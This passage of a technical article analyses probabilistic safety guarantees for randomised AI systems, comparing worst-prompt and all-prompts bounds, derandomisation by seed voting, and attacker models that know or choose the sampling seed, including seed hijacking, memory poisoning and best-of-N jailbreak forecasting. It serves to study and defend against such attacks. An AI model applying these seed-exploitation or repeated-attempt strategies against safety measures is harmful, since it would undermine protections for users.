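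Another library, GNU GMP, started its random number generator from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number under test. This is equivalent to always using the same column of the grid. Albrecht and colleagues constructed a 1024-bit composite that passed 15 rounds, the recommended minimum, on every run. The library's documented failure rate for 15 rounds is (1/4)¹⁵, about one in a billion. That rate is correct for any given number and a random seed, but, as in the diagonal system, every fixed seed can still have a number on which the test fails.

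### The worst prompt and the chance that any prompt fails

The proof that the all-prompts-at-once guarantee implies the prompt-by-prompt one contains a general inequality:

max over x of p(x) ≤ Pr[f(x, r) ∈ H for some x].

Let B(x) be the set of seeds that give a harmful answer to prompt x. The left side is the largest probability of any single B(x), which is the risk of the worst prompt. The right side is the probability of the union of all the sets B(x), which is the chance of drawing a seed on which at least one prompt fails.

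The two sides are equal exactly when one prompt's B(x) contains every seed that is bad for any prompt, apart from seeds with a total probability of zero. This is true of the column system, where all prompts fail on the same seed, the row system, where prompt 0 fails on every seed, and any program that ignores its prompt. The diagonal system is the opposite extreme, with 1% on the left and 100% on the right. If each prompt's one bad seed were chosen independently at random, the chance that a given seed is bad for at least one of the hundred prompts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

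The same inequality appears in encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Some of these methods occasionally fail to decrypt a correctly encrypted message, with a probability that depends on both the key and the message. In *Failing gracefully*, Hövelmanns, Hülsing and Majenz (2022) distinguish two ways to define the worst message. One can draw the key, find the message most likely to fail with that key, and average its failure probability over all keys, or one can fix the message before drawing the key. The first definition always gives a failure probability at least as high as the second.

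Earlier security proofs used the key-first rate. Hövelmanns and colleagues object that this amounts to giving the attacker the secret key. Their proof can instead use the message-first rate, along with a separate limit on how much the public key helps an attacker find failing messages.

### The union bound and 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts

A prompt-by-prompt guarantee does give some control over all prompts together. If there are N prompts, then

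Pr[f(x, r) ∈ H for some x] ≤ Σ p(x) ≤ N · δ, where the sum runs over all prompts.

This is the union bound. The sum counts each bad seed once for every prompt on which it fails, so it can't be smaller than the probability of the bad seeds. The first inequality is an equality when no seed fails on two prompts, as in the diagonal system, where 100 × 1% is 100%. The bound means that a prompt-by-prompt guarantee at δ implies an all-prompts-at-once guarantee at N · δ, so δ = 0.01/N is enough for an all-prompts-at-once risk of at most 1%.

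This works when the number of questions is modest. A shop with 1,000 products has 166,167,000 possible groups of three products. If a sketch of its sales records is wrong about any given group with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, it is right about every group with a probability of more than 98%.

The union bound also applies to test results. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, gets 300 clean answers for each, and claims with 95% confidence for each prompt that its harm probability is at most 1%. The developer should expect some of these claims to be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 are true, the developer needs 99.995% confidence in each, which takes 986 clean answers per prompt, only about three times as many.

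Lowering the harm probability itself is much harder because it is a property of the model, so extra test samples don't change it. There are also many prompts to cover. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, which is about a paragraph of text. The union bound is informative only if δ is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and limiting the chance of harm on at least one prompt to 1% requires a δ of 10⁻⁵⁰².

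Nobody can establish by sampling that a harm probability is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and a program with a short seed can't have a positive harm probability that small. A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. If just one of them gives a harmful answer to x, then p(x) is at least 5 × 10⁻²⁰. With a 64-bit seed, a harm probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ must therefore be exactly zero, so the union bound works only if we already know that no seed gives a harmful answer to any prompt. A positive probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ requires a seed of at least 1,661 bits.

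The union bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose a program ignores its prompt and outputs 100 tokens chosen uniformly at random, so that each possible text has probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. If exactly two of those texts are harmful, p(x) is 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and the union bound over 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts is 2, which is useless as a limit on a probability. But each seed produces the same text for every prompt, so the probability that some prompt gets a harmful answer is still only 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. A proof that accounts for how bad seeds overlap between prompts can therefore succeed where the union bound fails.

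### Fixing the seeds in advance

Repetition is another way to handle 10⁵⁰⁰ inputs. If a program gives the right answer more often than not, combining the results of many runs makes errors exponentially rarer. After enough runs, the error probability is small enough for the union bound to work over all the inputs. The seeds can then stay fixed, which turns the random program into a deterministic one. This is called derandomisation.

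Leonard Adleman published the basic argument in 1978, and Aspnes (2020) gives a short proof in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits. It never outputs a wrong "yes", and when the right answer is "yes", it outputs "yes" for at least half of all seeds. Draw a list of n + 1 seeds independently. For a given input whose right answer is "yes", the chance that all n + 1 runs fail to output "yes" is at most 2^−(n+1). There are at most 2ⁿ such inputs, so by the union bound the chance that the list fails for at least one of them is at most 1/2. At least half of all possible lists therefore work for every input. Given such a list, we can answer the question correctly for every n-bit input by running the program with each seed and outputting "yes" if any run does.

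The Miller-Rabin test fits this pattern, because it never rejects a prime. Suppose we draw 1,025 random seeds, each of which picks a base for any number under test. The chance that all of them miss a given composite is at most (1/4)¹⁰²⁵ = 2⁻²⁰⁵⁰. There are fewer than 2²⁰⁴⁸ composites of up to 2048 bits, so with probability at least 3/4 the seeds expose every one of them. Ten more seeds reduce the chance of missing any composite to about one in four million. GNU GMP also fixed its seeds, but its 15 are far too few for this argument. For small numbers, mathematicians have found short lists of bases that always work, such as 2, 7 and 61 for all numbers of up to 32 bits.

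When a program can err in both directions, one "yes" no longer settles the matter. Jukna (2020), in *Coin Flipping in Dynamic Programming is Almost Useless*, credits Bennett and Gill with extending Adleman's result to this case by majority vote. Suppose that on every prompt, each seed gives the wrong verdict with a probability of at most 1/4. Fix t random seeds and take the verdict that most of them give. The vote can go wrong only if at least half of the seeds err, which means that the share of errors is at least 1/4 above its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, puts the chance of this at

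exp(−2t · (1/4)²) = exp(−t/8)

or less. A list of seeds that works for every prompt exists if 10⁵⁰⁰ · exp(−t/8) is below 1, which means

t > 8 · 500 · ln 10 ≈ 9,210.

So about 9,200 seeds are enough, even if each has an error rate of 25%. With 9,248 seeds, at most 1% of the possible lists are bad. A sharper version of the inequality reduces the count to about 8,000, but the error rate of a single seed matters more. At 40%, the same calculation gives about 57,600 seeds, and at 50% no number is enough.

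Each extra prompt token requires about 92 more seeds, so a 100-token prompt takes thousands of runs for one verdict, and a million-token prompt takes about 92 million.

The proof shows that good lists exist, but as *Derandomization with Pseudorandomness* (2024) notes, it gives no way to find one. Checking a list directly would mean running it on all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. A developer who draws 9,248 seeds at random and keeps them has a 99% chance of holding a list that never errs, which is an all-prompts-at-once guarantee with δ = 1%. The developer can't tell whether the list they drew is one of the good ones.

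Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, apply the method to image classifiers, which attackers try to fool with tiny changes to a picture. Some classifiers defend themselves with random noise or random components. Ahmadi and colleagues draw t seeds in advance, let the resulting classifiers vote, and prove that the vote is nearly as robust as the original if

t = (100/η²) · ln(N/δ).

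Here N is the number of altered versions of a picture that the attacker can choose from. On most pictures, a single seed gives a wrong answer with probability below 1/2 − η, whichever version the attacker picks. With η = 1/4, N = 10⁵⁰⁰ and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 1.8 million seeds, 200 times as many as the calculation above, because the theorem's constant is loose. The guarantee holds for every altered version of a picture, but only on average over the pictures themselves.

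Ahmadi and colleagues used far fewer votes than any such proof requires. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, on a standard set of small photographs, and compared their vote with 30 votes from a network that draws new filters every time. The fixed networks were right more often, by 0.2 percentage points on unaltered pictures and by 0.5 to 1.5 points under three standard attacks. Part of the gain may come from training, because each of the 11 networks could adapt to its own filters. The theorem doesn't cover that adaptation.

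The fixed networks still misclassified between 33% and 37% of the pictures under attack. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker could move each value up or down by up to 8 steps out of 255. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, altered versions. By the calculation above, covering all of them would take about 70,000 votes if each seed erred a quarter of the time. The result with 11 votes is therefore evidence only about the three attacks.

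In the diagonal system, fixing a single seed raises the risk of the worst prompt from 1% to 100%, because some prompt always fails with that seed. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a related result for classifiers. Under its assumptions about the attacker, every deterministic classifier has a higher worst-case risk than some randomised one. Derandomisation avoids the increase in risk from fixing a seed only by combining enough seeds that few of them fail on the same prompt.

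### Votes on verdicts and votes on text

A majority vote over three seeds would fix the diagonal system if it gave verdicts, but it prints text. With the seeds 4, 58 and 91, at most one seed can equal the prompt, so at least two of the three verdicts would always be right. But given prompt 23, the system prints "4", "58" and "91", which are all harmless but all different, so none has a majority.

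Jukna calls majority vote a partly defined function because some lists of votes have no majority. The votes a, b, c, b, b have the majority b, while a, b, c, a, b have none. Sampled answers from a language model nearly always have no majority either, because most long answers are so improbable that even thousands of samples are unlikely to contain the same one twice. Voting works when there are few possible outputs and most seeds give the same correct one, but a question to a chatbot has a vast number of acceptable answers.

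Voting on one token at a time doesn't help either. With many seeds, the winning token is almost always the model's most probable token. The vote then reproduces greedy decoding, and the greedy answer to a successful jailbreak can be harmful.

A safety filter is a better candidate for a vote among fixed seeds because its output is a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a second language model reads the prompt and the proposed answer and decides whether to release or block the answer. If the prompt and the answer have 100 tokens each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and the calculation gives about 18,400 seeds.

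All of this assumes that the filter errs at most a quarter of the time on every input, including those an attacker designed to fool it. Where that is false, voting can make errors more likely. If a single verdict is wrong 40% of the time on some input, a vote of 101 verdicts is wrong about 2% of the time. If a clever wording raises the single-verdict error rate to 60%, the vote is wrong about 98% of the time.

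## What the attacker knows about the randomness

In the majority-vote example, a developer who fixes 9,248 random seeds can publish the whole list, because there is a 99% chance that no prompt will make the system fail, even if the attacker has read the list. In the diagonal system, where the answer is harmful if the seed equals the prompt, the developer must keep the next seed secret, because anyone who knows it can enter it as the prompt and get a harmful answer. Both guarantees allow a 1% risk, but only the first holds against an attacker who knows the seeds.

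### From pre-committed to seed-choosing attackers

All the attackers below may know the model's weights, the code and the sampling settings. They differ in what they know about the randomness r, and each can do everything the earlier ones can.

- A pre-committed attacker fixes every prompt before the system draws any randomness.
- An adaptive attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the answers to the earlier ones.
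- A seed-knowing attacker learns the randomness for a query before choosing its prompt.
- A seed-choosing attacker picks the randomness as well as the prompt.

The distinction between the first two comes from research on online algorithms, which have to answer each request before they receive the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994, first presented in 1990) defines an oblivious adversary as one who "must construct the request sequence in advance", knowing the algorithm but none of its moves. An adaptive adversary bases each request on the algorithm's answers to the previous ones.

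*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters with a small caching program. A computer has two memory pages, 0 and 1, and a cache that holds one of them. An attacker makes n page requests. If the cache doesn't hold the requested page, the request is a miss, and the program picks at random which page the cache will hold next. A pre-committed attacker, who chooses all the requests in advance, gets n straight misses with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a million for 20 requests. An adaptive attacker sees which page the cache holds, requests the other one, and gets a miss every time.

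Attackers who commit to their requests in advance can still exploit what they know about the program. After a hit, the cache keeps the page just requested. If the requests alternate between pages 0 and 1, the request after a hit therefore always misses, and about two thirds of the requests in a long list will miss.

For larger caches, Ben-David and colleagues use the ratio of a program's misses to the fewest possible with all requests known in advance. With a cache of 100 pages, no deterministic program can guarantee a ratio below 100, while the best randomised program guarantees about 5.2 against an attacker who fixes the requests beforehand. Against an adaptive attacker, evicting a random page guarantees only 100. If the adaptive attacker can also serve the same requests optimally in hindsight, randomness does not help, because some deterministic program can match any randomised program's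 guarantee.

### Matching attackers to guarantees for a single query

Suppose the attacker sends one query and the system draws a fresh, secret seed for it. Earlier answers give no information about that seed, so an adaptive attacker has no advantage over one who chose the prompt in advance. For both, the best chance of getting a harmful answer is the largest harm probability of any single prompt.

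To prove this, let X be the prompt that the attacker sends. It may be the result of months of work on a stolen copy of the weights, and the attacker may also pick it by rolling dice among several candidates. Either way, X is independent of r, so

Pr[f(X, r) ∈ H] = Σ Pr[X = x] · p(x) ≤ max p(x), where the sum and the maximum run over all prompts x.

Choosing prompts at random doesn't help the attacker, because the resulting chance of harm is a weighted average of the prompts' harm probabilities and can't exceed the largest of them. Knowing the model's weights can't raise that maximum either, because it already includes the prompts that only someone with the weights could find. The weights do help an attacker find the worst prompt, which may be very hard without them. A developer therefore needs the prompt-by-prompt guarantee in this case. It keeps every attacker's chance of causing harm to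 at most δ, and if it fails, an attacker can exceed δ by finding and sending a prompt whose chance is above δ.

An attacker who knows the seed r can choose the prompt X based on it, so X and r are no longer independent. The attacker sends a prompt that produces a harmful answer with that seed, if one exists, and so succeeds with probability Pr[f(x, r) ∈ H for some x]. This probability is at most δ exactly when the all-prompts-at-once guarantee holds. An attacker who chooses the seed succeeds with probability 1 if any pair of prompt and seed produces a harmful answer, and 0 otherwise. Only the certain guarantee rules out every such pair.

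The three systems with 100 prompts and 100 seeds show the differences. The table gives the attacker's best chance of success with one query.

| Attacker | Diagonal (seed r harms only on prompt r) | Column (seed 0 harms on every prompt) | Row (prompt 0 gets harm from every seed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the seed | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Knows the seed | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Chooses the seed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

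In the row system, the attacker doesn't need to know the seed. In the column system, an attacker who learns that the seed is 55 can try all hundred prompts and find nothing. Keeping the seed secret helps only in the diagonal system, where it reduces the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 1%.

An attacker may also have partial information about the seed. Suppose they get a clue with M possible values and send the best prompt for whichever value they see. For each value, the probability that the clue takes that value and the prompt succeeds is at most the prompt's overall harm probability, which is at most δ. Summing over the M values gives a total chance of at most M · δ. The diagonal system reaches this bound exactly. Knowing whether the seed is odd or even raises the attacker's chance to 2%, and knowing its last digit raises it to 10%. Each leaked bit at most doubles the risk, so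 if δ is one in a million, an attacker who learns ten bits still has a chance of at most about 0.1%.

An attacker's input can depend on the randomness even if the attacker fixes all of it in advance. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the attacker prepares the list 1, 0, and the program flips a coin that gives 0 or 1. If the coin gives 1, the program reads the first entry and stores it as z. If the coin gives 0, the program reads the first entry for another purpose and stores the second as z. So z always equals the result of the flip, though the attacker never saw it.

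A language model that browses the web could have the same problem. An attacker writes several pages in advance, and the model's random choices determine which one it reads and when. The planted text the model reads at a given step can therefore depend on what it has already generated, and a bound that treats each step's prompt as independent of the earlier randomness doesn't cover this case. The definitions still work if x stands for everything the attacker has planted and f for the whole browsing session, but the developer then has to prove the bound for the whole session.

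### Temperature zero, user-set seeds and weak generators

Ideal greedy decoding uses no randomness, so all four attackers have the same power. Every p(x) is 0 or 1, and a prompt-by-prompt guarantee with any δ below 1 means no prompt gets a harmful answer. Attackers who have a copy of the model can test prompts privately and know whether one will work before they send it.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends temperature 0 for safety-critical applications because behaviour is most stable there. In its tests, the model's decision to refuse or comply flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Stable behaviour makes testing more informative, but a prompt that gets a harmful answer every time is also stable. The flips at temperature 0 probably come from rounding and request batching. Batching depends on what other users send at the same moment, so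 a developer can't safely assume that an attacker has no influence over it.

Some services let the caller pass a seed so that developers can repeat a test. If the service uses the caller's seed directly as r, the caller is a seed-choosing attacker. With a harm probability of one in a million, finding a harmful seed takes about a million tries on average, but once someone has found one, that probability no longer limits the chance of success.

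A provider can offer repeatable answers without giving up control of the randomness by computing r with a cryptographic function from a secret key, the caller's seed and the prompt. The same request then always gets the same answer, but the caller can't predict r, and the chance of harm on one query is again p(x). Each new seed gives the caller one more attempt. If the provider leaves the prompt out of the function, different prompts with the same seed will share randomness, and the answers to some may help the caller predict the answers to others.

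The random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long stream of numbers that look random. A poor generator can favor some seeds or make the next seed predictable. If the hundred-seed diagonal system draws seed 7 a tenth of the time, p(7) is 10%, and the developer's figure of 1% is wrong. If all seeds are equally likely, the 1% figure is correct, but an attacker who can predict the next seed is seed-knowing and always succeeds. GNU GMP's generator was extremely predictable because it started from the same state every time.

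Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) therefore call for a cryptographic generator that starts from an unpredictable key, in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, a study of image classifiers that add random noise to their input. No feasible computation can distinguish such a generator's output from true randomness with an advantage of more than some tiny ε. A prompt-by-prompt guarantee proved at δ for true randomness then still holds at δ + ε. If a feasible attack did better, harmful answers would be more frequent with the generator than with true randomness by more than ε. Running the attack and having a judge check the answer would then distinguish the two, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires the judge to be a feasible program, and it covers only attackers with limited computing power.

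A cryptographic generator doesn't help if someone has tampered with it. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered generator can override a model's safety training without changing any of the model's probabilities. The paper also cites earlier work that used a manipulated generator to attack a certified defence for image classifiers. A certificate for p(x) then still holds for the model but guarantees nothing about the service that people use. The paper recommends taking random numbers from a separate hardware device, which is harder to tamper with than a software library.

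### Randomised defences as games

For image classifiers, Sharad and colleagues define a game that sets the order of moves. The attacker receives ordinary images, a limit on how much it may change each one, a number N of attempts, and as much information about the classifier as the scenario allows. The attacker can try out any image before submitting altered images one at a time, and the game runs the classifier on each submission. An attempt succeeds if the change is within the limit and the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wanted. The attacker's score is the share of the N attempts that succeed.

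Against a deterministic classifier, the attacker can submit a set of N altered images, each of which either fools the classifier or doesn't. Sharad and colleagues argue that the idea of a set of adversarial examples no longer makes sense when the classifier is randomised. The same image can succeed with one seed and fail with another, so it has a probability of success, just as a prompt has a harm probability, and the attacker's score is random. In one experiment, they ran 100 altered images of handwritten digits per attack through a classifier 200 times. Without noise, each image either always succeeded or always failed, but with noise, many succeeded only some of the time.

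The game allows only one submission per original image, so that attackers can't inflate their score with near-copies of a successful one. The score therefore measures how often single attempts succeed, not what repeated attempts could achieve. The best-informed attacker in the study knows the weights and the whole defence but not the noise the classifier will draw. The strongest attacks still defeated all three randomised defences that Sharad and colleagues tested, although more noise made the attacker compute longer or change the image more. Keeping the noise secret limits the attacker to the success probability of the worst image, but that probability can still be high.

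Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters* that randomness can still help. In their game, the defender chooses a classifier, and then the attacker, who knows it, chooses how to alter the images. The attacker also incurs a small penalty, such as λ times the share of images they alter. If both sides play deterministically, this game has no equilibrium. Every classifier has a best attack against it, but some other classifier does better against that attack, so whoever moves second has an advantage.

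The defender can reduce this advantage by choosing at random, for each image, between any classifier h₁ and a classifier h₂ that does as well as possible against the best attack on h₁. The defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. Pinot and colleagues prove that if α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ, the attacker's best result against the mixture, after the penalty, is strictly worse than against h₁ alone. They assume that the attacker knows both classifiers and α but chooses the alterations before the classifier is drawn. They also assume that the attacker doesn't randomise, but randomising wouldn't help, because it would again only average over the available attacks.

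Their toy example shows where the gain comes from. An attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Retraining it on attacked examples, the standard defence, blocks five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, which leaves seven. With a fifty-fifty mixture of the two classifiers, two of the original attacks always succeed, while the other six and three new ones succeed half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

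Pinot and colleagues tested the mixture on a standard set of small photographs. Under a strong attack, it classified 55% correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained with the standard defence. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 83% to 80%. These results are for particular attacks, and Pinot and colleagues say their method gives no certificate.

Randomizing helps only if the attacker must choose an attack before the draw. An attacker who knows which classifier was drawn can use the best attack against it. If the best attack succeeds against h₁ with probability a₁ and against h₂ with probability a₂, this attacker succeeds with probability α · a₁ + (1 − α) · a₂. That is at least the smaller of a₁ and a₂, so the defender would do at least as well by always using the stronger classifier.

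*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) uses the same order of moves in a definition. The attacker picks the alteration with the highest probability of error before the classifier draws its label. If no permitted alteration changes the probability of any set of labels by more than ε, an attack can raise the error rate by at most ε, because the wrong labels form one such set. This bound doesn't show that a noisy classifier beats every deterministic one.

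### When an equivalent component breaks the guarantee

Engineers often replace one part of a system with another that should behave the same. In a deterministic program, this is safe if the new part does only what the old one could have done. Research on distributed computing, in which several processes work at once on shared memory, shows that this check isn't enough to preserve a probability guarantee.

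The attacker in this research is the scheduler, which decides whose step comes next. The simplest shared object is an atomic register, a memory cell where each read or write happens in a single instant. Software often builds such a cell from simpler ones, so that a read or write takes several steps. The usual test of correctness is linearizability, which requires that in every run each operation appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. For deterministic programs, a linearizable register is indistinguishable from an atomic one (Aspnes 2002, *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, 2026 edition), but for randomised programs it can give very different results.

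Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011) give an example in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*. A register holds the value 1. A writer writes 2, flips a fair coin that gives 0 or 2, and writes the result. A reader reads the register once, and the scheduler orders the steps to make the value read as low as possible. If the register is atomic, a read before the first write gives 1, a read between the writes gives 2, and a read after both gives 0 or 2, which is 1 on average. No schedule brings the average below 1, even if the scheduler sees the coin.

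The register is now built from three one-bit cells, numbered 0 to 2, and its value is the number of the lowest cell that contains a 1. To write v, the writer sets cell v to 1 and then clears the cells below it. To read, the reader scans upwards until it finds a 1, then scans back down in case a lower cell has changed, and returns the number of the lowest cell where it saw a 1. The scheduler lets the reader scan up to cell 1 and then pauses it. The writer performs both writes, and the reader resumes its scan downwards. If the coin gave 0, cell 0 now contains a 1 and the reader returns 0. If the coin gave 2, cell 0 contains a 0 and the reader returns 1. The average value returned is 1/2.

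Each result is allowed on its own, since the atomic register could also have returned 0 after both writes or 1 before them. But whether the read counts as early or late now depends on a coin that the writer flipped after the read began. The scheduler didn't need to see the coin, because the order of steps is the same in both cases. A pre-committed attacker can therefore do something with the built register that an adaptive attacker can't do with the atomic one.

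The damage can go beyond a shifted average. *On Linearizability and the Termination of Randomized Algorithms* (Hadzilacos, Hu and Toueg, 2020) shows that a randomised program that finishes with probability 1 on atomic registers can lose this property on linearizable ones. Aspnes adds that such results justify suspicion but don't prove that any particular combination of program and register fails.

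Golab and colleagues define a stricter condition, strong linearizability, and prove that it protects guarantees against a scheduler that sees every coin flip immediately. For a weaker scheduler, which can't see a process's coin flip until that process next uses shared memory, they prove that no general condition of this kind exists. A guarantee proved against a stronger attacker is thus easier to preserve when parts change. *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, 2021) reports that strong linearizability is often impossible to achieve and shows how to modify many common implementations so that they approximately preserve the original probabilities.

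The proof for a single query assumes that the attacker sends the whole prompt before the system draws any randomness for the answer. If a product shows the answer as the model generates it and lets the user add input partway through, the user can choose that input after seeing the effects of some of the randomness. A bound proved for uninterrupted answers doesn't automatically cover this case.

The diagonal and column systems both give every prompt a 1% probability of harm, so no test that estimates harm probabilities prompt by prompt can tell them apart. Replacing the column system with the diagonal one makes no difference to an attacker who doesn't know the seed, but it raises the chance of success for an attacker who does from 1% to 100%. Likewise, switching between the dart method and the Gumbel method preserves every p(x) and any prompt-by-prompt guarantee, but a developer who has proved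 an all-prompts-at-once guarantee for one method has to prove it again for the other.

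## Repeated attempts with fresh randomness

An attacker whose first query fails can keep trying. If the system draws new, secret randomness for every answer, a per-prompt guarantee still limits the chance that any of the answers is harmful, but that limit rises with each query.

### The bound over T queries

Let every prompt x have a harm probability p(x) of at most δ, and let an adaptive attacker send T queries. Before each query there is a history h, which consists of all earlier prompts and answers and any dice the attacker has rolled. The attacker can use any rule to turn h into the next prompt X. Once h is fixed, X is one definite prompt, and the new seed r is independent of h, so

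Pr[f(X, r) ∈ H | h] = p(X) ≤ δ.

Whatever has happened so far, the next answer is therefore harmless with probability at least 1 − δ. The first answer is harmless with at least that probability, the first two are both harmless with probability at least (1 − δ)², and continuing to the last query gives

Pr[at least one of T answers is harmful] ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^T ≤ T · δ.

The proof requires only that each answer's harm probability, given everything before it, is at most δ. The answers can therefore depend on one another, and they usually do, because the attacker's later prompts depend on earlier answers. Reusing a seed can push this probability above δ, since earlier answers may then reveal something about the next one.

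An attacker who knows a prompt x with p(x) = δ reaches the first bound exactly by sending that prompt T times. Seeing the model's answers can help an attacker find such a prompt, but no strategy does better than repeating it.

If δ is one in a million, 10,000 queries produce at least one harmful answer with probability at most 1%. The bound rises to 9.5% for 100,000 queries, 63% for a million, and 95% for three million. To keep the risk over a million queries at 1%, a developer needs a δ of about 10⁻⁸. Establishing that δ by sampling would take about 300 million answers to a single prompt, none of them harmful.

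T is the total number of queries from all attackers, so a caller who requests ten answers to one prompt uses ten queries. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, may use 200 queries per task, so 5,000 tasks make a million queries.

### What belongs to the prompt

The two-page caching program keeps one page in its cache between requests. A request for the other page is certain to miss, so the probability of a miss given the history is 1 and the bound is trivial.

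A chatbot's responses also depend on earlier turns. Suppose the probability of a harmful response is at most 10⁻⁶ for every opening message, but rises to 5% once a certain harmless sentence has appeared in the conversation. A developer who proved the bound only for opening messages but applied it to both turns of a two-turn conversation would claim a total risk of at most two in a million. An attacker who can get the model to write that sentence in the first turn has about a 5% chance of getting a harmful response in the second.

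For the proof to work, x must therefore contain everything the model reads, including the whole conversation and any notes the system saves in one session and reads in another. Given the history, x is fixed, and the bound applies if p(x) ≤ δ for every x the system can reach. Starting a new chat doesn't reset a system that keeps notes. An attacker who influences a saved note once may change the harm probability of many later queries, including those of other users if they share the memory.

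Operators can make the claim easier to prove by storing less. For example, deleting the system's notes and limiting conversations to ten turns reduces the number of possible prompts. Each model update also creates a new f, and the bound has to hold for every version that answers any of the T queries.

Including the conversation in x also handles answers that are harmful only in combination with earlier ones. The harmful set depends on the prompt, so a judge who sees the whole conversation can count the answer that completes a dangerous recipe as harmful. A judge who sees each answer alone would pass all of them, and the bound would be true but wouldn't cover the combined harm.

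### Why measured success grows more slowly

Testers usually report the attack success rate at k, the share of targets (harmful requests or test scenarios) on which at least one of k attempts gets a harmful result. Measured success rates often rise much more slowly with k than the curve 1 − (1 − rate)^k, which comes from replacing δ in the formula with the success rate of a single attempt.

The main reason is that targets differ. Write θ for the chance that one attempt on a given target succeeds, averaged over the wordings the attacker might use. If attempts on the same target are independent, then

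attack success rate at k = average over targets of 1 − (1 − θ)^k.

If an attack succeeds on half of its attempts against ten of 100 targets and never succeeds against the other 90, its average success rate is 5%. If every target had that rate, the attack would break 40% of them within ten attempts and over 99% within a hundred. Instead, it breaks just under 10% in both cases, because it is almost certain to break each of the ten weak targets within ten attempts and never breaks the others.

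More targets survive than the formula predicts whenever rates differ between targets and k is more than 1. The function (1 − θ)^k is convex in θ (its graph bends upwards), so its average over unequal rates is larger than its value at the average rate.

Repeated attempts can succeed against a particular target even when the curve rises slowly. In the example, an attack on one of the ten weak targets succeeds within ten attempts with probability 99.9%. The bound over T queries uses the largest p(x), because an average would give no guarantee to the owner of a weak target.

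### Success curves for Beta-distributed rates

To predict the curve, one needs to know how the rates are spread over the targets. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1),

and its mean is α/(α + β). (This α has nothing to do with the confidence level in the Clopper-Pearson interval.) When α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, which describes a set of targets many of which are nearly immune.

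The share of targets still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^k. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^k only changes the exponent β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the average is a ratio of two integrals of the same kind. Written out, it is

S(k) = [Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For whole k this equals a simple product:

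S(k) = β/(α + β) · (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) · … · (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each factor describes one attempt. Among the targets that have survived j attempts, the next attempt breaks a share α/(α + β + j). That share shrinks as j grows, because the survivors are increasingly the hard ones. For large k the product is close to

S(k) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · k^(−α),

which is a power law. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of about 2.5, however many attempts came before.

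The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, so a single attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time on average.

| Attempts per target | Broken if all rates were equal | Broken with Beta-distributed rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.8% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive this curve and turn it into a forecasting method called SABER. They make n attempts on each target, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. Their best forecast needs only α and the unbroken share actually measured after n attempts:

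S(k) ≈ S(n) · (n/k)^α.

In the example, 26.4% of targets are unbroken after 100 attempts. The formula gives 10.5% unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and the true value is 10.6%. In the paper's experiments with real models, forecasts from 100 attempts per target missed the measured success rate at 1,000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline, according to the abstract. The introduction gives 1.25 for what seems to be the same comparison, but the improvement over the baseline is large either way.

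The same experiments show why one attempt per target is a poor basis for ranking attacks. Of two automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate at 15.

Feng and colleagues warn that α and β may change with the set of requests, the attack or the judge. The forecast also depends heavily on the nearly immune targets, which are the hardest to measure with a small test. After 100 failed attempts, a target with a success rate of one in 100,000 looks the same as one that can never be broken. The Beta curve always approaches 100%, so if a filter makes harm impossible for a fifth of the targets, the real curve never exceeds 80% and the forecast eventually becomes too high.

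### How well does a power law fit?

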